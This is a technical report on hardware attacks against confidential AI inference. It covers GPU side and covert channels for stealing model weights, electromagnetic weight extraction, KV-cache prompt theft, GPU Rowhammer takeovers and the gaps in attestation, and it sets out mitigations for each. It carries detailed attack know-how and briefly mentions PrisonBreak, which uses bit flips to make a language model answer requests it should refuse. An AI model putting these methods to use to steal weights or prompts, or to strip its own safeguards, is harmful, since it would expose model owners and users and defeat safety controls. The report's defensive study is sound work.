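Timing can reveal some secrets on a GPU, including encryption keys. According to *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026), such an attack normally needs a program whose work depends on the secret, hardware that makes this dependence measurable, and a method for recovering the secret from the measurements.

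Programs for AES, the standard cipher, can meet all three conditions. Many of them replace part of the calculation with table lookups, and the secret key helps determine which entries they read. A GPU reads for 32 threads at once. On an H100, if the 32 addresses need n different words from one memory bank, the read takes 2(n − 1) extra clock cycles. The attacker guesses one byte of the key, uses the encrypted output to work out which entries the program would have read if the guess were right, and predicts the delays. Of the 256 possible guesses, the right one gives the predictions that correlate best with the measured times. Han and Talbot recovered a full 128-bit key from such delays, but they timed the encryption program directly, which a co-tenant usually can't do.

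Running a language model is mostly matrix multiplication, and the program reads the weights in the same order whatever their values, because a weight's address depends on its position in the matrix. Basic arithmetic also takes a fixed number of cycles, which the compiler relies on when it schedules instructions. If a developer replaced every weight but kept the layers the same size, the GPU would do the same reads and multiplications for each token. The replies would change, and some would be longer or shorter, but a reply's length reveals very little about billions of weights. Timing does depend on the number and size of the layers and the amount of text, which is why the spies could recognise models and estimate lengths.

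Some software is an exception because it skips multiplications by zero to save time, so the values affect how long the work takes. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a timing attack on a network that runs this way. The attack predicted how the network would classify an input but did not recover its weights. An operator who adds such an optimisation should still check what it exposes. Power consumption also depends on the numbers a chip processes, and a GPU changes its clock speed with its load, so a co-tenant might in principle detect values through those changes in speed. However, none of the co-tenant timing attacks described above recovered any weights. Lin and colleagues did obtain another program's weights, but through corrupted page tables rather than a side channel.

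### How long the theft would take

A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each has 560 billion bits. The table shows how long it would take to send them through three covert channels, ignoring errors, and how long a 256-bit key would take for comparison.

| Covert channel | Bits per second | 70-billion-parameter model | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory, between two GPUs (Song and colleagues) | 20 | Nearly 900 years | 13 seconds |
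| Page-migration counters, between two partitions (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8,500 | About two years | 0.03 seconds |
| Memory-reading hardware inside one compute unit of an H100, under MPS (Han and Talbot) | 44 million | 3.5 hours | 6 microseconds |

The last channel is so fast because MPS clients on the same compute unit compete for the circuits that handle every memory read. Its speed was 20 million bits per second on the V100 and has risen with each GPU generation since. Low channel speeds therefore protect weights between partitions or separate GPUs, but not between MPS clients.

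All three rates are for a cooperating sender that already holds the secret, so the times in the table do not apply to a passive spy. If the victim's timing doesn't depend on the values of its weights, waiting longer won't reveal them.

An attacker with such a helper could use a covert channel to get round limits on outgoing traffic, like those in the draft SL5 standard. A channel of 44 million bits per second to a neighbour with its own internet connection would defeat these limits, so labs that rely on them should not let outsiders run programs on the same compute units.

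An attacker with a slow channel would do better to send the key that decrypts the weights than the weights themselves. In the hospital example, anyone could obtain the encrypted weights, so sending the key over the slowest channel, which would take thirteen seconds, would be enough to steal the whole model. Song and colleagues describe their covert channel as a way to extract a key or other short secret. The main protection is to attest the software that will hold the key.

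### Measuring the chip's emissions

Someone who can get close to the machine can pick up a signal that depends on the values it is processing. When a chip replaces one number in a register with another, the power it uses depends on how many bits flip, and the changing current gives off a faint electromagnetic signal.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this signal to recover weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. A layer of a neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. The GPU does this in steps, so a register holds a series of partial sums:

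sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

The attacker knows the inputs x and, having already found the earlier weights, knows the previous sum sⱼ₋₁. They try every value of the next weight wⱼ, calculate the new sum and predict how many bits will flip. They compare these predictions with recordings of many runs on different inputs, and the guess that matches best is the weight. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has only about 35,000 possible values, so a computer can try them all. Guessing eight such weights at once would involve far too many combinations to try.

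The attack takes a lot of preparation. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the network's design and could practise on an identical device. They removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a probe between small capacitors beside it. On the older board, recording took ten days and computing each weight took about six minutes.

*Kraken*, a follow-up by Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), targets tensor cores, the specialised matrix units that language models rely on. A tensor core combines the same weights with many different inputs at once. Kraken adds up the predicted bit flips from all of these calculations, whereas BarraCUDA would model one and treat the rest as noise. Kraken can also combine several moments when the network uses the same weight. Typical weights needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, and combining three moments cut the number to about 10,000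 for one weight. The researchers set three of every four inputs to zero so that each sum depended on a single unknown weight.

They also tried the attack from a distance. They pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran a language model, and tuned a radio receiver to the card's clock frequency.

| Experiment | GPU | Position of the sensor | Model | Weights recovered |
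|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | Beside the chip | EfficientNetB0, an image model with millions of weights | 9,564 |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | Beside the chip | EfficientNetB0 | 316 |
| Kraken, near | Jetson Orin Nano | At the chip's surface | Small two-layer image network | All 288 in the first layer |
| Kraken, far | RTX 4090 | One metre away, behind glass | Llama 3.2, with about 1 billion weights | One exactly; two narrowed down |

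The last result depends on the researchers' assumption that they already knew seven of every eight weights. The GPU processes weights in groups of eight, adding up the eight products of weight and input before it writes the result to a register. Knowing seven left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one of the three matrices they tested, and fifth and twelfth in the others. Without the seven known weights, an attacker would have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight. They would also have to hold part of the model's internal input constant, which is hard to do with a language model. The researchers say the attack currently has limited practical use from a distance. The antenna did clearly pick up the number of tokens in each reply, because every token produced its own burst of activity.

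None of this comes close to copying a large model. At BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight, extracting 70 billion weights would take one computer about 800,000 years. The work is easy to divide among many computers, and Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded company or a state could extract all of EfficientNetB0. An H100 is also a harder target than a Jetson because it has 132 compute units, compared with one on the Nano and eight on the Orin Nano. The attacker would have to find the active ones and might need several probes.

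An attacker may not need to steal every weight, however. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, thin matrices of width 8 contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 secret weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. At six minutes per weight, one computer would need about nine months to recover them, provided the attack worked on such a model at all.

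Encryption doesn't stop these attacks, because the compute units work on unencrypted numbers even in confidential mode. The attacker has to be near the machine, so the threat comes from technicians, intruders or dishonest operators. After BarraCUDA, NVIDIA advised preventing physical access. Metal shielding should block the signal that an antenna would pick up. Developers can defend against a probe by shuffling the order of the multiplications or masking the values with random numbers, but this slows the model down.

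A co-tenant can't put a probe on the chip, but that is less of an obstacle on FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can configure themselves. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a remote power attack on cloud FPGAs that stole a neural network's input data. GPU tenants can run programs but can't build new circuits, so they have no comparable power sensor.

### Recording traffic on the PCIe link

A person with physical access may have a much easier option. The weights have to cross the PCIe link before a GPU can run a model, and a device on that link can record them directly, so the attacker doesn't have to infer them from a side channel. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes Hermes, an attack published in 2021 that reconstructed neural networks without any loss from PCIe traffic alone. The raw bytes are enough because AI software stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads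 them in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out where each layer begins. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes, which would cross an H100's PCIe link in little more than a second at full speed.

Confidential mode stops this attack on the PCIe link, but not a similar recording of Hopper's unencrypted NVLink traffic.

Jain and colleagues propose an additional defence for weights already in GPU memory. Their software scatters each layer across the physical memory, so that someone who copies the raw contents gets fragments in the wrong order. They say this makes theft harder but doesn't guarantee secrecy. Anyone who also obtains the record of where each fragment went can reassemble the model, so the method doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the host.

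### Stealing prompts through a shared cache

Prompts are easier to steal than weights because they are short and the attacker can check guesses one piece at a time. When two requests begin with the same text, a model server can reuse the results stored for that text in its KV cache, so the second reply starts sooner. If the server shares this cache among all its users, an attacker can send a guess and infer from how soon the reply starts whether someone else has recently sent the same words.

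An attacker who can confirm each token of a prompt before guessing the next needs at most V × L attempts, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and L is the number in the prompt. Guessing the whole prompt at once could take Vᴸ. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, confirming each token cuts the maximum from a 91-digit number to 640,000, and an attacker who guesses well needs far fewer.

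*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PROMPTPEEK, an attack that used a second language model to propose likely next tokens in a prompt. The attack tested these guesses on a server running Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on an A100. The serving software, SGLang, gives priority to requests that match more of the cache, so the server answers a correct guess before wrong ones, and PROMPTPEEK identified correct guesses from the order of the replies.

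With no prior knowledge of the prompts, the researchers recovered 1,075 of 1,333 in full and part of another 236. They report an average success rate of 95%, which includes partial recoveries. Knowing part of a prompt greatly reduced the number of requests needed. For one prompt based on a public fitness-plan template, 60 requests were enough to recover the user's gender, age, weight and height. Without background knowledge, recovering a whole prompt took about 1,500 to 4,800 requests on average, depending on the type of prompt. Unusual words took the most requests. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it.

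These tests of cost and success had only one victim sending prompts. In a separate experiment, the attacker recovered much shorter text with more than about 200 simulated users, because the server ran out of memory and deleted old cache entries before the attacker could test them.

Other users' requests also blur the timing. Abu Bakar (2026) measured this in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, using a server with real users that ran the serving software vLLM. Under normal traffic, a cached request was faster than an uncached one in 79% of comparisons. When two extra programs sent requests continuously, the figure fell to 63%, where 50% would mean no signal. An attacker can repeat the test and take the majority result, which at 63% would be right about 80% of the time after nine comparisons if they were independent. Abu Bakar does not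 regard a busy server as a defence. Two short trials on SGLang were inconclusive.

Repeating a test can mislead an attacker, because the first request puts the guess into the cache and a wrong guess may then look correct the second time. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by running the same sequence of guesses where no victim had sent anything and comparing the results.

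### When the provider reports the cache hit

Sun and colleagues didn't need to measure response times, because commercial providers charge less for cached text and so report how many input tokens came from the cache. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic by workspace. This protects customers who buy directly, but many buy through relays, companies that forward requests to several providers and pay the bills. A relay may send requests from thousands of customers under a single account, so the provider treats them as one customer with one cache.

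The researchers tested five open-source relay programs. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default. With a shared account, all five let one customer detect another's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, 12 of the 28 model listings they tested had the same leak, and those 12 carried about a third of the traffic in the study.

Detecting text the attacker already has is easier than recovering unknown text. Providers typically reuse a cached prompt only when its opening matches the new one for hundreds of tokens or more, but coding assistants begin every request with long, public instructions, which give the attacker a starting point. On one live route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive positions of a secret they had planted, 16 bits in all. That is much less than Wu and colleagues recovered in the laboratory, but it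 shows that step-by-step recovery can work on a commercial service, at least when the attacker has a short list of candidates for each position.

### Keeping users' caches apart

The direct fix is to give each user, or each group of users who trust one another, a separate cache. vLLM labels each stored block of text with a hash that also covers everything before it. A server can add a different value, called a salt, for each user:

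h₁ = H(salt, block₁), and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, blockᵢ)

Two users with different salts get different labels for the same text, so neither can hit the other's cache entries. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), which also covers timing leaks more generally, lists this option as part of vLLM since version 0.9, in a request field called `cache_salt`. The server has to choose the salt from the customer's verified identity. If customers could set it themselves, an attacker could use the victim's.

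Separate caches are slower because the server has to process common text again for every user. Abu Bakar cites SafeKV, a system that isolates only the entries it considers sensitive. It delayed the first token of a reply by about 12%, compared with 50% for complete separation, but its protection depends on recognising which text is sensitive. Sun and colleagues suggest sharing the public instructions at the start of a request and separating everything after them. They estimate this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

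*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) proposes, as a partial defence, that users share cached text only in units of several tokens. In the paper's simulation, an attacker who could test single tokens recovered 91.5% of them. With four-token units and 100 plausible choices for each token, the attacker would have 100⁴ = 100 million combinations to try, instead of 400 separate guesses. The defence helps least when the text is predictable, as in a form with only a few likely answers.

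Confidential mode doesn't prevent this theft, because it puts no boundary between users of the same server. Relays also need to pass each customer's identity to the provider's cache. Separate accounts alone may not be enough, since Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces and a relay may have many more customers than that.

The table gives the best result for each kind of attacker and asset. A dash means the experiments above did not test that combination.

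| Attacker | Weights | Prompts and replies | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant who only times the hardware | None, but can recognise a known model | Reply length and, for some models, refusals | None across tenants; a full AES key when timing the encryption directly |
| Co-tenant with a program inside the victim's environment | None sent in tests; 3.5 hours for 70 billion parameters at the fastest rate | Could use the same channel | 13 seconds for 256 bits at the slowest rate |
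| Another user of the same model server | None | 1,075 of 1,333 prompts in full | – |
| Person with a probe at the chip | 9,564 from one image model | – | – |
| Person with an antenna one metre away | One weight exactly | Number of tokens in a reply | – |
| Person recording PCIe traffic | Whole network, if the traffic is unencrypted | Readable in principle, if unencrypted | – |
| Host operator, ordinary server | Whole model | All text | Any key in memory |
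| Host operator, confidential GPU | None | Sizes and timing of transfers | None |

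## Flipping bits in another tenant's GPU memory

With Rowhammer, a tenant can change someone else's data in GPU memory, whereas the attackers in the timing experiments could only observe other tenants. Researchers have used such changes to read the whole memory. The attacker only has to run programs on the GPU. The attack happens while the GPU is working, so it can alter a GPU that passed attestation minutes earlier.

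### How accessing one row changes another

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds or so. Each access to a row makes the rows beside it leak faster. If a program accesses one row often enough before the next refresh, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. The program never uses that bit's address, so page tables can't prevent the change.

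Researchers have studied Rowhammer in CPU memory for over a decade. GPUs looked harder to attack because their memory takes about four times as long to respond as CPU memory, NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses belong to which row, and the memory chips refresh the neighbours of heavily accessed rows more often. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) described the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card.

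### One flipped bit in a model

The researchers tested an RTX A6000 (a workstation card that clouds also rent out), an A100 and an RTX 3080. On each card, they spent about 30 hours attacking each of four banks, which are sections of memory that open one row at a time. They found eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on the other two.

Even a few flips can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction m:

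w = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)

Flipping the top bit of e from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,550. Flipping one of the lower bits of m may change the weight by 6% or less.

In the experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns on the A6000. The attacker found a weak cell in its own memory and released that memory, and the victim's program then stored weights there. The researchers tried four of their flips on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction and made almost no difference. None of the flips could do serious damage to models with 32-bit weights. The attack also relied on a memory manager that reuses released memory immediately, and the researchers didn't test the attack with CUDA's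 standard memory manager.

A victim would soon notice a model that is nearly always wrong, but more careful changes could be harder to spot. Lin and colleagues, whose GPUBreach attack came a year later, cite *PrisonBreak*, which uses at most 25 targeted bit flips to make a language model answer requests it should refuse.

### NVIDIA's advice to turn on error correction

In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on system-level ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from the Volta generation to Blackwell. AMD's *GPUHammer* bulletin gives similar advice for AMD cards with GDDR6, the type of memory on the A6000.

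ECC stores extra check bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a small block and detects two, but three can look like a single error, which the hardware miscorrects. All eight bit flips in GPUHammer were single-bit errors, so ECC would have corrected them.

On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. It is off by default on these cards. GPUBreach found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC still off.

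### From one bit to the whole memory

In 2026, three teams independently attacked page tables instead of weights. The attacker flips a bit in one of its own page-table entries so that the entry points to another page table, then edits that table to reach any address on the GPU. The victim's data doesn't need to be near the attacker's in memory.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 high-end NVIDIA cards from the Ampere and Ada generations. Nearly all of the A6000s were vulnerable, so the card in the GPUHammer tests was probably not unusually weak. Their method produced an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in GPUHammer.

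In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked one level higher, in the directory the GPU uses to find its page tables. A flip there made the GPU use a false page table written by the attacker. The attack worked on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an A6000.

GPUBreach used its access to change a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, while the library was in GPU memory. This cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so checking them would not have revealed the cause.

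All three attacks could also reach the host. GDDRHammer and GeForge altered page-table entries to point to main memory instead of GPU memory. This works only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

GPUBreach also worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU still lets the GPU write to certain buffers in main memory, where NVIDIA's driver reads the GPU's messages. The driver did not check a length value in these messages, so the researchers could supply a false length and make the driver overwrite its own memory. From there they gained full administrator rights on the host. Driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 had this weakness. NVIDIA could fix it by checking every value that arrives from the GPU, but that would protect the host and not the other tenants on the GPU.

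The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. ECC still appeared to be a sufficient defence, because all of these attacks had been run with it off.

### How GPUThor got past ECC

*GPUThor*, presented in November 2026 by a team that includes the GPUHammer researchers, describes a way to disturb the memory much more intensely. The table compares the five attacks on the A6000. All flip counts are with ECC off.

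| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the A6000 | Result | Access to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | None |
| GeForge | 18 | Read and wrote all GPU memory | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Read and wrote all GPU memory | With the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Read and wrote all GPU memory | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Read and wrote all GPU memory, even with ECC on | With the IOMMU on |

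These approximate counts are from *GPUThor*, which uses 95 flips per bank for GDDRHammer. Hu and colleagues report an average of 129, but the difference is small compared with GPUThor's rate, which is about 150 times as high.

The researchers also found flips on the A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 had the highest rate, about 377,000 per gigabyte. With so many flips, some fall in the same block. Across four banks on each of the four cards, the researchers counted 387 pairs of flips that ECC could detect but not repair, and two groups of three flips that it could miss.

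They then turned ECC on and repeated the attack on their own A6000. They couldn't do this on the other three cards, which they rented from a cloud provider that doesn't let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack takes over the host on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

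The A6000 had 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one that it corrected wrongly. When the GPU detects an unrepairable error, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop all running programs. Until then, programs can still use the corrupted data, including corrupted page tables. The researchers judged 26 of the 94 errors suitable for a takeover. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

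Using the wrongly corrected error, the researchers took over the host even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors let them do so only with the IOMMU off, because the GPUBreach method takes longer than 10 milliseconds. The evidence that an attacker can defeat ECC and the IOMMU together is therefore one error on one card. The attacker was the card's only tenant in these tests, so the researchers didn't show that an attacker can steal another tenant's data with ECC on. An attacker who controls the page tables could probably steal it, because ECC doesn't restrict who can read memory.

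Crashing the GPU is much easier. The A6000 had about one unrepairable error per hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. If a cloud provider takes 0.3 hours to restart the server each time, the card is out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. On a shared card, the other tenants would also lose their work.

### NVIDIA's revised advice

NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU. It also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how tenants share GPUs. A driver update doesn't fully solve the problem.

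Turning on the IOMMU is sound advice, since it blocked the attack that used detected errors. NVIDIA says the IOMMU can block or substantially limit a takeover of the host, but GPUBreach shows that this protection also depends on the driver. The IOMMU doesn't protect tenants on the same GPU from one another.

Monitoring can help too, because a sudden rise in corrected errors may reveal an attack. On these cards, however, the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and attackers can also read it. A lasting fix requires memory with stronger error correction or better defences against Rowhammer. In the meantime, NVIDIA could change its driver to keep page tables away from users' data, which would block the known ways of corrupting the tables.

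### Data-centre GPUs with stacked memory

No one has published a successful Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM, the stacked memory in NVIDIA's main AI chips.

| GPU | Memory | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips on all four |
| A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | No flips with GPUThor |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips with GPUThor |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips with GPUThor |
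| A100 | HBM2e | No flips with GPUHammer |
| H100, H200, B200 | HBM3 or HBM3e | Not tested in these studies |

The results for HBM are encouraging but don't prove that it is safe. The GPUThor team tested only 1 gigabyte of memory on each of the unaffected models, using methods it had developed on other cards. The A100 was tested only with GPUHammer, which found eight flips on the A6000, a card that later proved far more vulnerable. Lin and colleagues also cite laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips, outside a GPU, flipped bits after about 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with about 12,300 for the A6000.

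The A100 and later HBM GPUs have ECC inside the memory chips, which hides single-bit flips and makes an attack harder. They can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so one tenant's attack is less likely to stop everyone's work. Neither feature reliably stops an error of three or more bits. The Next Web cites a report that a takeover could still work on the A100, but it would require bit flips that nobody has yet produced on that GPU.

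### MIG and confidential mode

MIG gives each partition its own memory channels, so two tenants never have data in the same bank. GPUHammer therefore expects MIG to stop one tenant from flipping bits in another's data, but doesn't test this. Page tables are a harder case, because an attacker can corrupt its own. If that happened inside a partition, the other tenants' safety would depend on whether the hardware rejects addresses outside it. GPUBreach lists MIG as "unknown".

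They also list confidential computing as unknown. A confidential GPU belongs to one virtual machine, so there is no other tenant on the chip to attack, and the host can't run programs there. The remaining risk is that code inside the virtual machine, such as a malicious software package, could attack other programs in it. The unified memory that GPUBreach relies on is available in confidential mode. Redirecting a page to main memory should fail, because the GPU keeps programs inside its protected region, but no one has published a test of this.

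### Would encrypting the memory help?

Many encryption schemes work on blocks of 16 bytes. If a GPU encrypted its memory with one of these schemes but didn't check whether the encrypted data had changed, one flipped bit would turn the whole block into random data when the chip decrypted it.

This would make it much harder to take over the page tables. An entry has 46 bits for the page number, which allows about 70 trillion values, but a card with 48 gigabytes has only about 12.6 million pages of 4 kilobytes. If the GPU rejects page numbers outside its memory, only about one scrambled entry in 5.6 million would point to a real page.

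However, ruining a model would become easier. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, and a flip anywhere in it would scramble all eight. Each has a 50% chance of ending up with its top exponent bit set, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁸ ≈ 99.6%. Without encryption, the flip has to hit a weight's top exponent bit to do the same kind of damage. Some other forms of encryption, such as counter mode, offer even less protection, because flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data.

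An integrity check works better. The chip stores a short authentication code with each piece of data and recomputes it on every read, so it can reject data that has changed. Lin and colleagues write that such codes on page-table entries would fully stop GPUBreach. An attacker could still cause crashes by corrupting data, because the chip would reject it. The AES-GCM tags in confidential mode don't help here because they protect data only while it crosses the link to the GPU.

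### Would a new attestation report reveal the flip?

A new attestation report would almost certainly miss a flipped bit in a tenant's data, because it covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the weights, page tables or library code in its memory. The GPU could therefore sign a correct report while an attacker was using a corrupted page table.

The memory repairs that NVIDIA describes do alter the measurements, but they change the hardware, and a single flipped bit doesn't.

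A tenant can detect damage to a model by rehashing the weights in GPU memory and comparing the result with the original hash. This check would miss GPUBreach's change to cuBLAS, because that change left the weights intact. It would also miss an attacker who only read the weights.

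## What a passed attestation check does not guarantee

The GPU that will run the hospital's model has passed attestation, and the key broker has released the key. The check shows only that a GPU with a key certified by NVIDIA recently signed a list of hashes, and that those hashes match values the developer accepts. To conclude that the weights on that GPU are safe, the developer must also make assumptions about the firmware, the vendor, the CPU, the machine's location, the silicon and the program. Any of these assumptions can be false while the check still passes.

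### Approved firmware can have flaws

A measurement identifies firmware but doesn't show whether it is secure, so a version with an undiscovered flaw still passes. Outsiders have little chance of finding such flaws in NVIDIA's firmware, because most of the components behind confidential mode are closed-source. Gu and colleagues also think that NVIDIA widened the attack surface by trying to keep existing programs working. It added encryption to several older data routes instead of designing a single new one.

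A platform with known flaws can also pass attestation if the vendor is slow to change its verdict. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022 vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. It also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data.

Independent audits of the source code would make this assumption safer. A cheaper step is for the developer to raise the minimum version in its attestation policy on the day a vulnerability is disclosed.

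### Changes after the measurement

An attacker can also change the programs and data in GPU memory, which the measurements don't cover, as Rowhammer does by flipping bits.

Ordinary programming errors can have a similar effect. In a buffer overflow, a GPU kernel writes past the end of its block of memory. An attacker who controls the input can use this to overwrite the address of the next function and make the GPU run the attacker's code. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe a "mind control" attack that uses such an error to replace some of a neural network's kernels with ones that do nothing, which can reduce the network's predictions to random guesses.

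Attesting the GPU again would not reveal flipped memory bits or an overflow. Authentication codes on GPU memory would catch the flipped bits but not the overflow, because the GPU would compute a valid code for whatever the faulty kernel wrote. Detecting the overflow requires observing the program while it runs.

### Dependence on the vendor

Even a customer who runs the verifier locally relies on NVIDIA for each GPU's certified identity, the reference values and the revocation service.

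The damage from a stolen NVIDIA key would depend on what the key signs. A thief who could sign reference manifests could list malicious firmware as good, but secure boot would still block it without a valid firmware signature. A thief who could certify GPU identities could certify a key of their own and, without needing a GPU, use it to sign a report that passes attestation for a machine with no protection. A government could achieve the same result by forcing NVIDIA to sign on its behalf.

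An accidental error in the reference values can make a genuine GPU fail attestation or let a GPU pass when it shouldn't. When NVIDIA's memory repairs made genuine Hopper GPUs fail, NVIDIA had to tell customers that such failures were not a security vulnerability. Staff who get used to ignoring failures may then ignore a real one. If the reference values include something they shouldn't, the error would cause no failures and so might go unnoticed.

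The developer can protect itself by keeping its own list of hashes for firmware it has tested. A forged manifest can't add to that list. A list of individual GPU identities, recorded when the machines arrive, gives similar protection against falsely certified GPUs.

Customers also have to assume that nobody kept a copy of the GPU's private key when NVIDIA fused it into the chip. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, suggests replacing such keys with physical unclonable functions. These are circuits that derive a key from tiny, random differences between transistors, so the factory has no key to write or copy. Heat and voltage affect the output, so the chip has to correct it each time it derives the key. Manufacturers already use these circuits widely in small connected devices. They wouldn't protect customers if the manufacturer secretly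 added another circuit that reads out the key.

### How memory devices defeated CPU protection

A confidential GPU depends on the CPU to protect its virtual machine, so Asad and colleagues call the CPU the trust anchor. In 2025, researchers showed that cheap devices attached to a server's memory could defeat the CPU's protection.

Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt protected memory deterministically. If K is the key, a the memory address and P the data, the CPU stores

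C = E(K, a, P)

Intel's server memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Someone who can read the memory traffic can't decrypt the data without the key, but can see when a value repeats. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers didn't have this weakness because it changed the encryption on every write. Intel dropped this from the server version so that it could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

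*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The device worked with DDR5, the memory in recent servers, and cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device only recorded traffic, and only from one of the server's memory channels, so the researchers changed the host's operating system, as a dishonest host operator could, to place the data they wanted on that channel.

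Their main target was a signing key. To sign a message, the CPU chooses a secret random number k and processes it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it fetches an entry from a table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table would have 16 entries. The researchers worked out what each entry looked like in encrypted form, so every fetch revealed another part of k. In ECDSA, a standard signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. Anyone who knows k and the hash h of the message can calculate the private key d:

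d = (s × k − h) / r mod n

Researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation on a machine that had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign attestation reports for any software, including software running with no protection.

AMD's newest server processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to prevent attacks of this type. The interposer bypassed this defence by reading the memory traffic directly, and the researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine.

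Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that alters memory traffic on servers with the older DDR4 memory. KU Leuven puts the device's cost at less than 50 euros. It behaves normally until someone flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt or replay encrypted memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). On Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect a small part of a program called an enclave, this gave the researchers full read and write access to protected memory. An attestation check made before someone flips the switch wouldn't show what the device can do afterwards.

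### What this meant for GPU evidence

Chuang and colleagues then tested dstack, a toolkit for running containers in Intel-protected virtual machines. They combined forged Intel reports with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. A chat interface for a language model and a tool for hosting programming notebooks both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

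The researchers didn't have to break into a GPU, because a GPU's report doesn't show which CPU is using it. A GPU elsewhere can sign a fresh nonce and supply valid certificates and measurements. Normally, the driver in the virtual machine links the two by checking the attached GPU, and the CPU's report shows that nobody has altered the driver. If the CPU's report is forged, that link can't be trusted. A broker that accepted both reports would send the model's key to an ordinary server, where the attacker could read the weights.

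Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks on the memory bus outside the scope of their protection. Intel wrote that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against tampering or replay, when attackers have physical access. It did not plan to list the SGX attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected but does not change that position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

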